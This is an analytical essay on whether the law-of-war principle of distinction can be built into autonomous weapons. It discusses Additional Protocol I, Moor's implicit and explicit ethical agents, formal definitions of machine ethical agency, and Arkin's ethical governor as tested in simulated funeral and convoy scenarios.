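# Can the Principle of Discrimination Be Built into Autonomous Weapons? Moor's Implicit and Explicit Ethical Agents

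## The duty to tell targets from civilians, and the weapons in question

In war, a soldier may shoot at enemy soldiers but not at civilians, prisoners or people too badly wounded to fight. Philosophers call the moral form of this requirement the principle of discrimination, and lawyers call the legal form the rule of distinction. An autonomous weapon picks out and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on, which raises the question of whether engineers can build the requirement into a machine. The philosopher James Moor distinguished machines whose design keeps their behaviour acceptable from machines that hold ethical principles and apply them, so building in the requirement could mean making either kind.

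### The rule in the treaty

The main treaty text is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I. Its basic rule, Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants at all times. They must also tell military objectives from civilian objects, and may aim their operations only at military objectives. The United States has never ratified the Protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, counts distinction as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

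Article 43 of the Protocol defines combatants as members of a party's armed forces, except medical personnel and chaplains. Armed forces are organised groups under a command that answers to that party. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and a few related groups, such as inhabitants who take up arms on their own initiative against an invader. It lists no features that identify a civilian, such as dress, age or behaviour, and some critics think a programmer can do nothing with a definition of that form. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat him as one, but the Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt.

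Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A villager who fires on a patrol is therefore a lawful target while he is doing it, even though he belongs to no army. A soldier is a lawful target by membership alone, even when he is asleep. The Protocol does not list the acts that count as direct participation, and lawyers still disagree about cases such as a civilian who drives an ammunition truck.

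Soldiers are also protected from attack while they are *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"). Under Article 41, a person is *hors de combat* if he is in the enemy's power, "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. In each case he must also abstain from any hostile act and not try to escape. The article protects anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat*, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse.

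Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank passes almost anywhere because of its nature, while a bus passes only when it is carrying troops. An attacker who doubts whether a house, school or place of worship is serving the enemy's military effort must presume that it is not.

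Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Even a careful, well-intentioned commander can therefore break the rule by choosing the wrong weapon.

### The moral principle behind the rule

The principle of discrimination is part of just war theory, which concerns when a state may go to war and how people may fight it. The principle forbids deliberate attacks on people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack. The legal rule makes this idea workable by replacing the hard question of who is morally liable with questions about membership and conduct that both sides can, in principle, answer in the same way.

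The legal rule is not an exact replacement for the moral one. Revisionist just war theorists argue that a soldier who defends his country against aggression has done nothing to make himself liable to be killed, although the law allows the invading troops to shoot at him. On that view, a machine that applied the legal rule perfectly would still kill people it is morally wrong to kill. But in the cases that matter most for autonomous weapons, those of the shepherd and the surrendering soldier, killing is both illegal and morally wrong.

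Proportionality is a separate requirement in both law and morality. It forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the incidental harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. An attacker can therefore identify every person correctly and still violate it.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines one as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, sound or a radar return. The system compares the readings with a target profile, a stored general description of a kind of target, and strikes if they match. The user therefore does not choose the particular person or object the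 weapon hits, and probably will not know when or where it will strike.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, together with some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target) and the rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. It reports that, mines aside, militaries today typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, that civilians are usually absent or fenced out, and that an operator can nearly always step in. These uses challenge the view that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with distinction, because the target is military by nature and there is hardly anyone else around to hit. Compliance is harder when the target is a person, or an object like the bus.

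A remotely piloted drone can look identical to an autonomous weapon from the ground but fall outside the ICRC's definition. The Turkish news site Anews notes in an explainer that such a drone may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to its human operator. In that case, it is not an autonomous weapon even if it flies itself. A missile that locks on to a target a person has already picked also falls outside the definition.

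Software that only recommends targets is also excluded. The ICRC calls these tools decision support systems and treats them separately because a person still has to order the strike. That person may have spent only ten seconds on the recommendation, so the distinction can seem small in practice. It also matters less for some questions, such as whether software can tell a fighter from a shepherd. Software that cannot will make the same mistake whether its output goes to an officer or directly to a weapon, although the officer may catch the error.

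The definition above is disputed. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) sort the competing definitions into two families. They call the one above the standard view. The United States Department of Defense shares it, defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them. Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view covers too much, because it groups a landmine with a missile-armed drone, and arguably with a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and posts propaganda at them.

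The other family of definitions, the "demanding" view, sets a higher bar for autonomy. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could lawfully field a weapon of that kind, because nobody could test it adequately beforehand, so the definition settles the legal question in advance. This seems too harsh on Taddeo and Blanchard, who say only that such a weapon *may* be able to alter the rules by which it changes state. But the general worry is sound. We should have to find out whether a weapon can discriminate,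 and the standard view leaves that question open.

Diplomats have had a similar dispute in Geneva, where states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that in September 2025 they argued over adding "identify" to "select and engage". By December, the CCW expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) contained all three verbs. Adding "identify" can narrow the class of weapons covered, since a weapon might select among targets that a person had already identified. According to a UN transcript of the group's final session in 2026, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human specifies only a category of targets and the system works out which objects to attack within it.

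### A man with a rifle

Suppose an autonomous weapon is monitoring the ground near a village, and its target profile covers armed people. A man with a rifle comes into view, and he could be any of four people.

| Who he is | May the weapon's user attack him? | What settles it | What a camera might pick up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A soldier | Yes | He belongs to the enemy's armed forces | A uniform, if he is wearing one |
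| A shepherd | No, unless he is taking a direct part in hostilities | He belongs to no armed force and is not fighting | Everyday clothes, perhaps some sheep |
| A fighter laying down his weapon | No, once he has clearly expressed an intention to surrender and so long as he does nothing hostile | What he intends, and whether he has made it plain | A lowered rifle, raised hands |
| A wounded man | No, if he cannot defend himself and does nothing hostile | The state of his body | A man on the ground, perhaps blood |

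The rifle is the easiest thing to see, but all four men have one, and it doesn't show whether any of them is a lawful target. A fifth armed man could work for a civilian medical unit. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, the staff of such a unit may carry light personal weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and the unit keeps its protection.

The soldier differs from the shepherd in belonging to an armed force, which is a fact about organisation and command that nobody can see directly. A uniform is good evidence when there is one, and Article 44 obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing for it. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, the same article lets a fighter in ordinary clothes keep his combatant status if he carries his weapon openly during the engagement and while visibly deploying for it, but the shepherd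 also carries his openly. The evidence that would tell them apart is mostly outside the image: where the man came from, whom he reports to, whether people in the village know him, and what he was doing yesterday. If he is a civilian, whether he is directly participating in hostilities depends on what he is doing now and why, and walking uphill with a gun is consistent with almost any answer.

Surrender should be easier to recognize, because the law requires a clear expression that others can perceive, such as raised hands. But in the seconds before, a man bending to put his rifle on the ground looks much like a man crouching to fire it. People can also fake the signs. Article 37 bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian, which suggests that such deception happens.

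A camera may pick up signs of a wound, such as blood and stillness, but it may not show whether a soldier lying behind a rifle is dying or taking aim. A wound also doesn't by itself protect a soldier from attack. A soldier with a bullet in his leg who can still shoot, and has not given up, remains a lawful target, so the attacker has to judge what he can still do.

Whether someone is a lawful target can change while the weapon is running. The ICRC argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. If the ICRC is right, the user has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make while active would be lawful. A user who activates it at noon may correctly believe that only soldiers are on the hill, but that judgment doesn't cover a soldier who surrenders ten minutes later.

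A human sniper faces much of the same difficulty. A scope shows him little more than a camera would, and snipers make mistakes. He may be able to wait, shout a warning or radio someone who knows the village. If doubt remains, under Article 50 he must presume that a possible civilian is a civilian, but Article 41 contains no matching presumption for a man who may be surrendering, only the standard of what the sniper should have recognised.

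The rifleman example also helps separate questions that "can discrimination be built in?" combines. One is whether a machine can sort targets correctly, so that it fires on the soldier and spares the other three. Another is whether it can contain the rule itself. A ship's gun that fires only at objects with the speed and radar signature of a missile may sort very well on an empty sea, even if its software contains nothing about civilians. Conversely, a program could store Article 41 word for word but have no sensor that can distinguish a raised hand from a raised weapon.

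Accuracy also bears on whether anyone should allow the machine to act on its own classification, but it may not be decisive. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. Better sensors could in principle weaken that argument, but not the ICRC's other argument, that the people who plan, order and carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful and cannot hand that task to a machine. Someone who accepts this second argument would object to the weapon on the hill even if it had never misclassified anyone.

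## Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A ship's gun may sort its targets well without containing any rule about civilians, while a program may store such a rule but be unable to apply it. Moor supplied the usual names for this difference, although weapons were not his main concern. He set out his scheme in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), where he told computer scientists that they were already doing machine ethics, or soon would be, whether they knew it or not. He restated it, with small but important changes of wording, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

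### From watches to people

Moor's weakest category is the ethical impact agent, a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the demand for child jockeys. Camel owners in the Gulf had used children because they were small and light, and the University of Oxford (2017) describes traffickers buying or kidnapping them from countries such as Sudan and Bangladesh, some at six months old. Every weapon is an ethical impact agent, so the category doesn't distinguish a discriminating weapon from a landmine.

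An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually about safety or security. Moor's examples are cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground or on a collision course, and cash machines, which have to pay out the right amount and often cap daily withdrawals. He calls such responses "designed reflexes".

A design can also be faulty or become outdated. Moor imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It works until the end of 1999, then treats new dates as older than old ones, although nobody has changed the code. A weapon that recognises enemy trucks by their shape would fail in the same way if the enemy army sold its trucks to farmers.

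Explicit ethical agents can "identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations" and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to take his examples from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots have three laws built into their brains: do not harm a human or let one come to harm, obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and protect yourself unless that breaks either of the others. Moor thinks these are bad laws. Applied literally, the ban on letting humans come to harm might send robots around the world to prevent accidents, or make a robot assistant obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. He still counts Asimov's robots as explicit ethical agents, so a machine doesn't need good principles to qualify.

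The last category is the full ethical agent, which makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor doubted that robots would become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if ever. Some people draw a bright line here and hold that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all. Moor rejected that view, but Wandmacher (2016) defends it against him in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*.

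### Acting according to ethics and acting from it

In Moor's shortest account, explicit ethical agents differ from implicit ones by acting *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. The wording recalls Kant, whose example was a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, make much the same point about the cash machine: its behaviour is consistent with honesty, but considerations of honesty play no part in producing it.

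In the same way, the ship's gun acts according to the principle of discrimination, at least on an empty sea. A weapon that acted from the principle would need to hold some version of it and spare a man *because* he was surrendering.

Moor uses chess to answer the objection that a machine without a mind can't act from ethical principles. A chess program represents the board, has the rules for legal moves and calculates a good one. An explicit ethical agent would do the equivalent with an ethical situation. The chess program doesn't have to be conscious to play well. Moor thinks what matters is that it receives the right information and processes it acceptably, and he sees no reason why ethics should be different.

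His reply on free will is similar. He takes the worry to be that people need freedom to overcome a weak or selfish nature. A robot need not have that nature, so engineers might make it "more like angels than we are". And a chess program can play at championship level even though the laws of physics and its code determine every move.

The chess analogy counts against the claim that only a conscious being could reach the right answers. It works less well for someone who cares how the answer was reached, because we don't mind why a bishop moved, whereas the contrast between acting from ethics and acting according to it depends entirely on why the agent acted. Moor's 2007 text reduces this difficulty by requiring only that an explicit agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. But if acting as if it had principles is enough, the explicit agent differs from the cash machine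 mostly in range. The cash machine has a fixed response to a fixed situation, while the explicit agent adapts its principles to new situations.

Temptation is one reason to think that ethics requires freedom, but the reply on free will leaves out another, which is that we blame people only for what they could have avoided. Moor deals with responsibility separately. He says that a robot that is not a full ethical agent has no rights, so we can hold it causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it. That may be enough for a faulty cash machine, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the death when an autonomous weapon kills a shepherd.

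Moor thought the most serious objection was that computers lack common sense, which ethics depends on heavily. He was writing well before today's language models. He expected explicit agents to do worse than people in many settings but well enough in a few. He did not think they would need an algorithm for ethics, since people manage without one. He wanted to judge their competence case by case, mainly by the justifications they could give.

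Moor advised aiming for explicit agents. Full ethical agents were too ambitious for the time being, and settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". One sentence in his 2009 conclusion gives a reason for studying robot ethics in general that is missing from the 2007 version: the growing use of predator drones and "battle bots" where civilians are present. He does not say that anyone should let such machines choose their own targets. He holds that even if a robot were competent to make a decision, we might be right to keep that decision for ourselves, as a person might prefer to choose her own dinner. One could therefore accept Moor's whole scheme and still agree with the Red Cross that only people should judge whether an attack is lawful.

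### Three places to draw the line

There are at least three ways to distinguish implicit from explicit ethical agents, and which kind a weapon is depends on the distinction used.

The most common test is whether the system represents ethical principles. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped establish machine ethics as a field, wrote in 2007 that an implicit agent behaves ethically "without an explicit representation of ethical principles", while an explicit agent represents ethics and acts on that knowledge. Formosa and Ryan adopt this wording. They contrast software that uses ethical categories in its internal programming with a kettle whose circuit breaker merely makes it safe. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) similarly counts a system as explicit if it considers right and wrong when making decisions.

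Another test is whether the machine can break the norm. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, say that a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. They credit Moor with this idea, but it fits his examples badly. Moor uses Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, to illustrate what an explicit agent would be like. Robby cannot kill a human even if someone orders him to, so by this test he is an implicit agent where killing is concerned.

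Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also ask whether we rely on the machine's own autonomous decisions to secure compliance. If a toaster electrocutes someone, it has malfunctioned. The same would be true of a future toaster that gave excellent dietary advice, because its autonomy in giving that advice has nothing to do with keeping its users alive. Similarly, a weapon could choose its own route, timing and targets and still be an implicit agent with respect to civilians, if something other than its own decisions protects them.

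Inability and reliance usually occur together, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues treat them as one idea. But a weapon that guards a fenced area is implicit only by the reliance test. Its users rely on the fence, not on the weapon's judgement, to keep civilians alive, though the weapon is still able to shoot a civilian who climbs over. Many existing autonomous weapons are in roughly this position, which makes reliance the more useful test for them.

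Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say people might want to rely on a machine's judgement because most important norms are too vague and too sensitive to context to work without interpretation. For instance, a self-driving car should sometimes break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, and its designer can't list every such case in advance. The law on direct participation in hostilities seems to be a norm of this kind.

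They reject the representation test because it requires someone to inspect the machine's internal logic. They think modern systems are so opaque that a regulator could not use a classification that depends on such inspection. This is a fair complaint against the Andersons' wording, but less fair to Moor, who in 2007 allowed for machines that merely act as if they had principles. He also recommended understanding such machines through what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

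How we classify a machine depends on which test we use. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because that maximises happiness. They call it a simple explicit agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues consider a machine that receives a table of numbers for possible outcomes and calculates which action maximises utility. They call it implicit because it does not reason autonomously about the ethics of its choice. Formosa and Ryan also classify Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that checks a weapon's proposed attacks against coded rules, as explicit, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues classify it as implicit.

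Later papers disagree about what separates implicit from explicit agents. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (2023) calls a machine explicit if it contains ethical rules or algorithmic constraints. *Immune Moral Models* (2021), which follows the 2018 paper, calls machines implicit if engineers design them from an ethical theory downwards, and explicit only if they learn what is ethical from experience or supervision. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) presents a learning agent that its creators call explicit, although they suspect that Moor would have called it implicit. If they are right, the reason can't be that the agent learns, since Moor said that a machine might acquire ethical knowledge by training a neural network. Calling a weapon "an explicit ethical agent" therefore means very little unless the speaker says which test he is using.

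### A tank, an ambulance and the 2018 definitions

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues are the only ones of these authors to put the distinction into mathematics. They define it for a machine facing a particular choice, with $A$ as the set of actions open to it. They then need the following:

- $G_\beta$ is the set of actions that we permit, judging from outside by our own expectations.
- $G_\alpha$ is the set of actions that the machine (or in practice its developer) treats as permitted.
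- $x \sim_\beta y$ means that we regard actions $x$ and $y$ as ethically equivalent, and $x \sim_\alpha y$ means that the machine treats them as equivalent.
- $C$ is the set of actions that would be evidence of a defect, because the maker promised that the machine would not do them.

They assume that anything equivalent to a permitted action is also permitted, and that no permitted action is a defect ($C \cap G_\beta = \varnothing$).

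A machine is *implicitly* ethical at $A$ if:

- we regard all the actions it treats as permitted as equivalent: $x \sim_\beta y$ for all $x, y \in G_\alpha$;
- every other action is a defect, and nothing else is: $A \setminus G_\alpha = C$;
- it treats nothing as permitted that we forbid: $G_\alpha \subseteq G_\beta$.

It is *explicitly* ethical at $A$ if:

- whenever it treats an action as permitted, it does the same for every action we regard as equivalent: if $x \in G_\alpha$ and $x \sim_\beta y$, then $y \in G_\alpha$;
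- it never treats a permitted action and a forbidden one as equivalent: if $x \in G_\beta$ and $x \sim_\alpha y$, then $y \in G_\beta$;
- it could do something forbidden that would not be a defect: $(A \setminus G_\beta) \setminus C \neq \varnothing$.

The original examples are household appliances, but the definitions also fit a weapon with three options: fire at an enemy tank, hold fire, or fire at an ambulance. Suppose the ambulance is only carrying wounded people and hitting the tank would not cause excessive harm to civilians.

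| | Fire at the tank | Hold fire | Fire at the ambulance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do we permit it? ($G_\beta$) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the weapon treat it as permitted? ($G_\alpha$) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it a defect, if the maker guarantees compliance? ($C$) | No | No | Yes |
| Is it a defect, if the maker can't guarantee compliance? ($C$) | No | No | No |

If the maker guarantees that the weapon will never fire at an ambulance, then firing at one is a malfunction, like the toaster's. That is the only action the weapon does not treat as permitted and the only one that counts as a defect, and the weapon treats nothing as permitted that we forbid. It is then implicitly ethical, provided that we also regard firing at the tank and holding fire as equivalent.

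Now suppose that nobody can give the guarantee. Firing at the ambulance is still forbidden, but it could be a wrong choice rather than a defect, so the weapon meets the last condition for explicit agency. Unreliability alone doesn't make it an explicit ethical agent, though, because it must also tell the vehicles apart. If its software classes both tanks and ambulances as "large vehicles", it treats a permitted action and a forbidden one as equivalent, so it is not an explicit agent.

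On these definitions, a machine can be explicitly ethical and still make immoral decisions. A weapon could qualify even if it distinguished ambulances from tanks perfectly and came to treat attacks on both as permitted. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this because they think explicit agency depends on how a machine reasons, not on what it decides.

They also prove that no machine can be both implicitly and explicitly ethical at the same $A$. If the weapon is explicitly ethical, firing at the ambulance is forbidden but is not a defect. If the weapon is also implicitly ethical, it treats every action that is not a defect as permitted, and every action it treats as permitted is permitted. Firing at the ambulance would then have to be both forbidden and permitted.

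The proof concerns a single choice, so a weapon could still be implicit when it faces a tank and an ambulance and explicit when it faces a man who may be surrendering. This fits Moor's view, stated in 2007 and repeated in 2009, that one agent could be of more than one type. The definitions do exclude a sliding scale within one choice, though Moor said in 2007 that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be "only a matter of degree". He did not repeat that point in 2009.

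They also leave a gap between the two classes. Most people would say that destroying a tank and its crew is not ethically equivalent to holding fire, even if both are allowed. If so, the weapon with the guarantee fails a condition for implicit agency. It isn't explicit either, since the only forbidden action is a defect. Calling two actions equivalent whenever the rule of distinction allows both would close the gap, but that seems a thin notion of ethical equivalence.

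Another weakness is that the definitions depend on the maker's promise. Read literally, they would let a manufacturer turn an implicit agent into an explicit one by removing that promise from the contract, as long as the software could tell the vehicles apart. The paper's informal account is better because it depends on whether anyone *can* guarantee the machine's behaviour. However, it gives no figure for how reliable a prediction must be to count as a guarantee, and for a weapon the difference between one error in a thousand and one in a million would matter a great deal.

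On that reading, a maker who can guarantee that a weapon will comply with the rule of distinction has not built an explicit ethical agent, however much law the software contains. An army therefore cannot have both a weapon that is an explicit agent in this sense and proof that it will never attack a civilian. On the representation test there is no such conflict. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* even treats verification as a duty of developers who build explicit systems, because such systems are not full moral agents and developers have to ensure that they reason ethically.

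Dyrkolbotn and colleagues do allow for a weaker guarantee, that the machine will always take certain considerations into account. A maker might be able to show that a weapon always checks for signs of surrender before it fires, but not that it never fires on someone who is surrendering. They compare this to the standard of due care that the law applies to people, and think that ordinary product liability fits only implicit agents. But they were writing about civil claims over products. It is far from clear that the law of war should treat a strike on an ambulance as the weapon's own wrong choice, and the Red Cross's position would rule out doing so.

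### Other scales, and European law

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, think part of the trouble is that "ethical" has two meanings in Moor's terms. An "implicit ethical agent" behaves as ethics requires, while an "explicit ethical agent" reasons about ethics. They prefer to separate these properties, since a machine can have either without the other.

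They also distinguish hard ethical reasoning from trivial ethical reasoning. Their example is a machine that watches a patient through a camera, infers the patient's blood sugar and offers insulin when it is above a set level. Inferring blood sugar from video is a difficult factual problem, but applying the rule is trivial. The case of the tank and the ambulance seems similar, because the rule "don't fire at ambulances" is easy to apply but an ambulance is hard to recognise through smoke. A villager carrying ammunition is a harder case, because even with a perfect view of him the machine would have to work out what the rule implies.

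In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen propose a scale that also allows for degrees. It runs from operational morality, where the designers have settled the values in advance, through functional morality, where the machine can itself assess and respond to moral considerations, to responsible moral agency. These levels correspond loosely to Moor's implicit, explicit and full agents. But Wallach and Allen treat autonomy and sensitivity to values as separate dimensions, and argue that engineers should develop them together. A weapon can have a great deal of autonomy and almost no sensitivity to values, a danger that Moor's single scale does not show.

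In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield says the step from Moor's impact agents to implicit agents is fairly small, the step to explicit agents is much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents is huge. He thought researchers had arguably reached explicit agency, but only in a handful of "minimally ethical" demonstrations. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes Moor's definitions as useful for a first indication but too loose for technical distinctions, and criticizes him for never defining a moral agent.

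Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, asks whether the scheme is still useful to regulators after the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. He proposes keeping Moor's four categories and adding to them. He wants regulators to consider how people use a system and who depends on it, as well as its design, and to rate its complexity, autonomy and predictability. He classifies most current AI as implicit on the grounds that its moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. That description seems doubtful for systems that learn their behaviour from data.

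Predictability is a sensible addition, and it is close to what Dyrkolbotn and colleagues mean by a guarantee. But Czyszczoń concedes that the thresholds for his ratings still need empirical work, so regulators can't yet rely on them to identify weapons too unpredictable to use. He also claims that autonomous weapons trigger the strictest oversight because they have high autonomy and low predictability. Such oversight may be a good idea, but the AI Act does not require it, because the Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

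## The view that the rule can be written into the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out to design a weapon that contains ethical rules. In 2006 he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office, which funded it for three years. Its best-known product is the ethical governor, which blocks any proposed attack that breaks its coded rules. According to Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, people generally credit Arkin's team with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

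### The case for coded rules

Lawyers and officers have already put much of the rule of distinction into words that a programmer could start from. Treaties state the rule, and armies turn it into rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops on a particular operation when they may fire. Most of these orders forbid, permit or require an action. A programmer can express them in deontic logic, a formal language for such rules, and let a computer work out the consequences. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the logic often "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are so explicit.

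He also values being able to find out why a robot held its fire. He told Weng that a neural network may give good results but can't provide an explanation for them afterwards, whereas a system with coded rules can show which rule stopped it. After a strike on an ambulance, investigators would want to know whether the weapon lacked a rule about ambulances or had the rule but mistook the ambulance for something else, because those faults need different repairs.

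Coded rules also offer a kind of guarantee. Nallur (2020) explains in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that a program that always satisfies a constraint is mathematically certain never to reach the state the constraint rules out. This certainty applies only to the world as the program represents it. But for a rule such as "never fire outside this area", a good map and a working position sensor may be enough to make the guarantee useful.

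*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for putting autonomous systems under legal control, points out that a military system may lose its communications or act faster than a commander can intervene. In those cases, any check on the attack has to be built into the weapon.

Arkin's larger argument is that human soldiers break the laws of war often enough that a robot could do better. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* treats this as his main point and advises readers not to dwell on the architecture, some of which is already dated. But someone could accept Arkin's claims about soldiers and still doubt that coded rules would make a robot behave better than they do, so the architecture has to be judged separately.

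### From proposed attack to shot

Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, the device that kept a steam engine running within set limits. His own governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. Engineers can bolt it on to an existing robot without redesigning the rest. Formally, if $P_{\text{l-unethical}}$ is the set of lethal responses that break the rules, the governor has to ensure that the robot's actual response $\rho$ is never a member of it:

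$$\rho \notin P_{\text{l-unethical}}$$

It does this by letting a proposed attack through or replacing it with a null response, which in the prototype meant that the robot carried on with its mission. The steps are:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. Perception software gives each possible target a class $p$, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty $\lambda$. The system compares $\lambda$ with $\tau$, the certainty threshold for that class on that mission. A target below the threshold is ineligible, though the robot could manoeuvre to get a better look.
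3. An evidence module turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
4. A logic interpreter collects the active rules and evaluates the prohibitions. If the conditions of even one prohibition are met, the governor blocks the attack.
5. The interpreter then evaluates the obligations. At least one must apply, or the governor blocks the attack.
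6. If the attack has passed both checks, another module looks for a weapon and a release point that keep harm to civilians low. If it finds no acceptable combination, the governor blocks the attack.

Each rule is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, an English description, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical form for the interpreter. Rules from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement for the current mission go into short-term memory.

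Arkin's governor is stricter than the law because it permits an attack only when there is an obligation to attack. Additional Protocol I allows a soldier to attack enemy combatants but does not require him to. A robot with the governor would attack them only if its rules of engagement required it. But once an obligation applies and the other checks are clear, the robot lacks a soldier's freedom to let a lawful target go.

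### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. They reported two scenarios in detail. In both, an unmanned aircraft searches for enemy forces along a planned route. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and may attack only inside two designated kill zones. The team made the control software propose an attack on every enemy target it had identified, so that the governor would have proposals to evaluate.

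In one scenario the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone, and the control software proposes to attack them. The evidence module asserts that the target is a muster of troops, that it is in the kill zone, that the system has discriminated it and that it is near a cultural landmark. One of the stored prohibitions has this logical form:

$$\text{TargetDiscriminated} \wedge \text{TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark}$$

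Both parts are true, because the map data list the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The governor blocks the attack and reports the rule it applied.

Most people would welcome the result, but it depends entirely on the location. Nothing in the rule concerns mourning or the soldiers' families who might be standing beside them. If the same soldiers walked back to their barracks through the kill zone, the prohibition would stop protecting them once they were far enough away.

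The coded rule also forbids attacks on anything near cultural property, whereas the legal rule in its description forbids attacks on the property itself. Whoever translated the law into logic made that choice. It adds protection here, but an enemy who learned of it could shield his trucks by parking them among the graves.

In the other scenario, the aircraft finds a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and the rules of engagement oblige the aircraft to engage enemy convoys, so the decision passes to the module that estimates collateral damage.

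For the demonstration, the team made up the numbers that module needs. They gave the GBU-12 a 90% chance of neutralising a convoy of two to four vehicles and assumed that it would harm civilians within 2,000 feet. For the Hellfire, the figures were 20% and 20 feet. They also made a hypothetical table that matches the acceptable level of collateral damage to the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The table allows no collateral damage at 1 and a low level at 2, the value for this mission.

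The module starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release points. It discards any point from which the bomb would damage the hospital or, in this case, the apartment building, then estimates the casualties for the points that remain. It finds a release point for the GBU-12 that spares both buildings. No release point removes the danger to civilians completely, and the governor permits the attack even though it may kill the people in the taxi.

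The system has identified the taxi correctly and the aircraft aims at the convoy, so any deaths in the taxi would not be a failure of discrimination. Whether the attack is lawful therefore depends on proportionality, which the governor checks by looking up a number in the table. Arkin told Weng that a human assigns the military necessity of a target. That person has a lot of power, because at level 5 the table allows even high collateral damage, so this part of the check no longer limits the attack.

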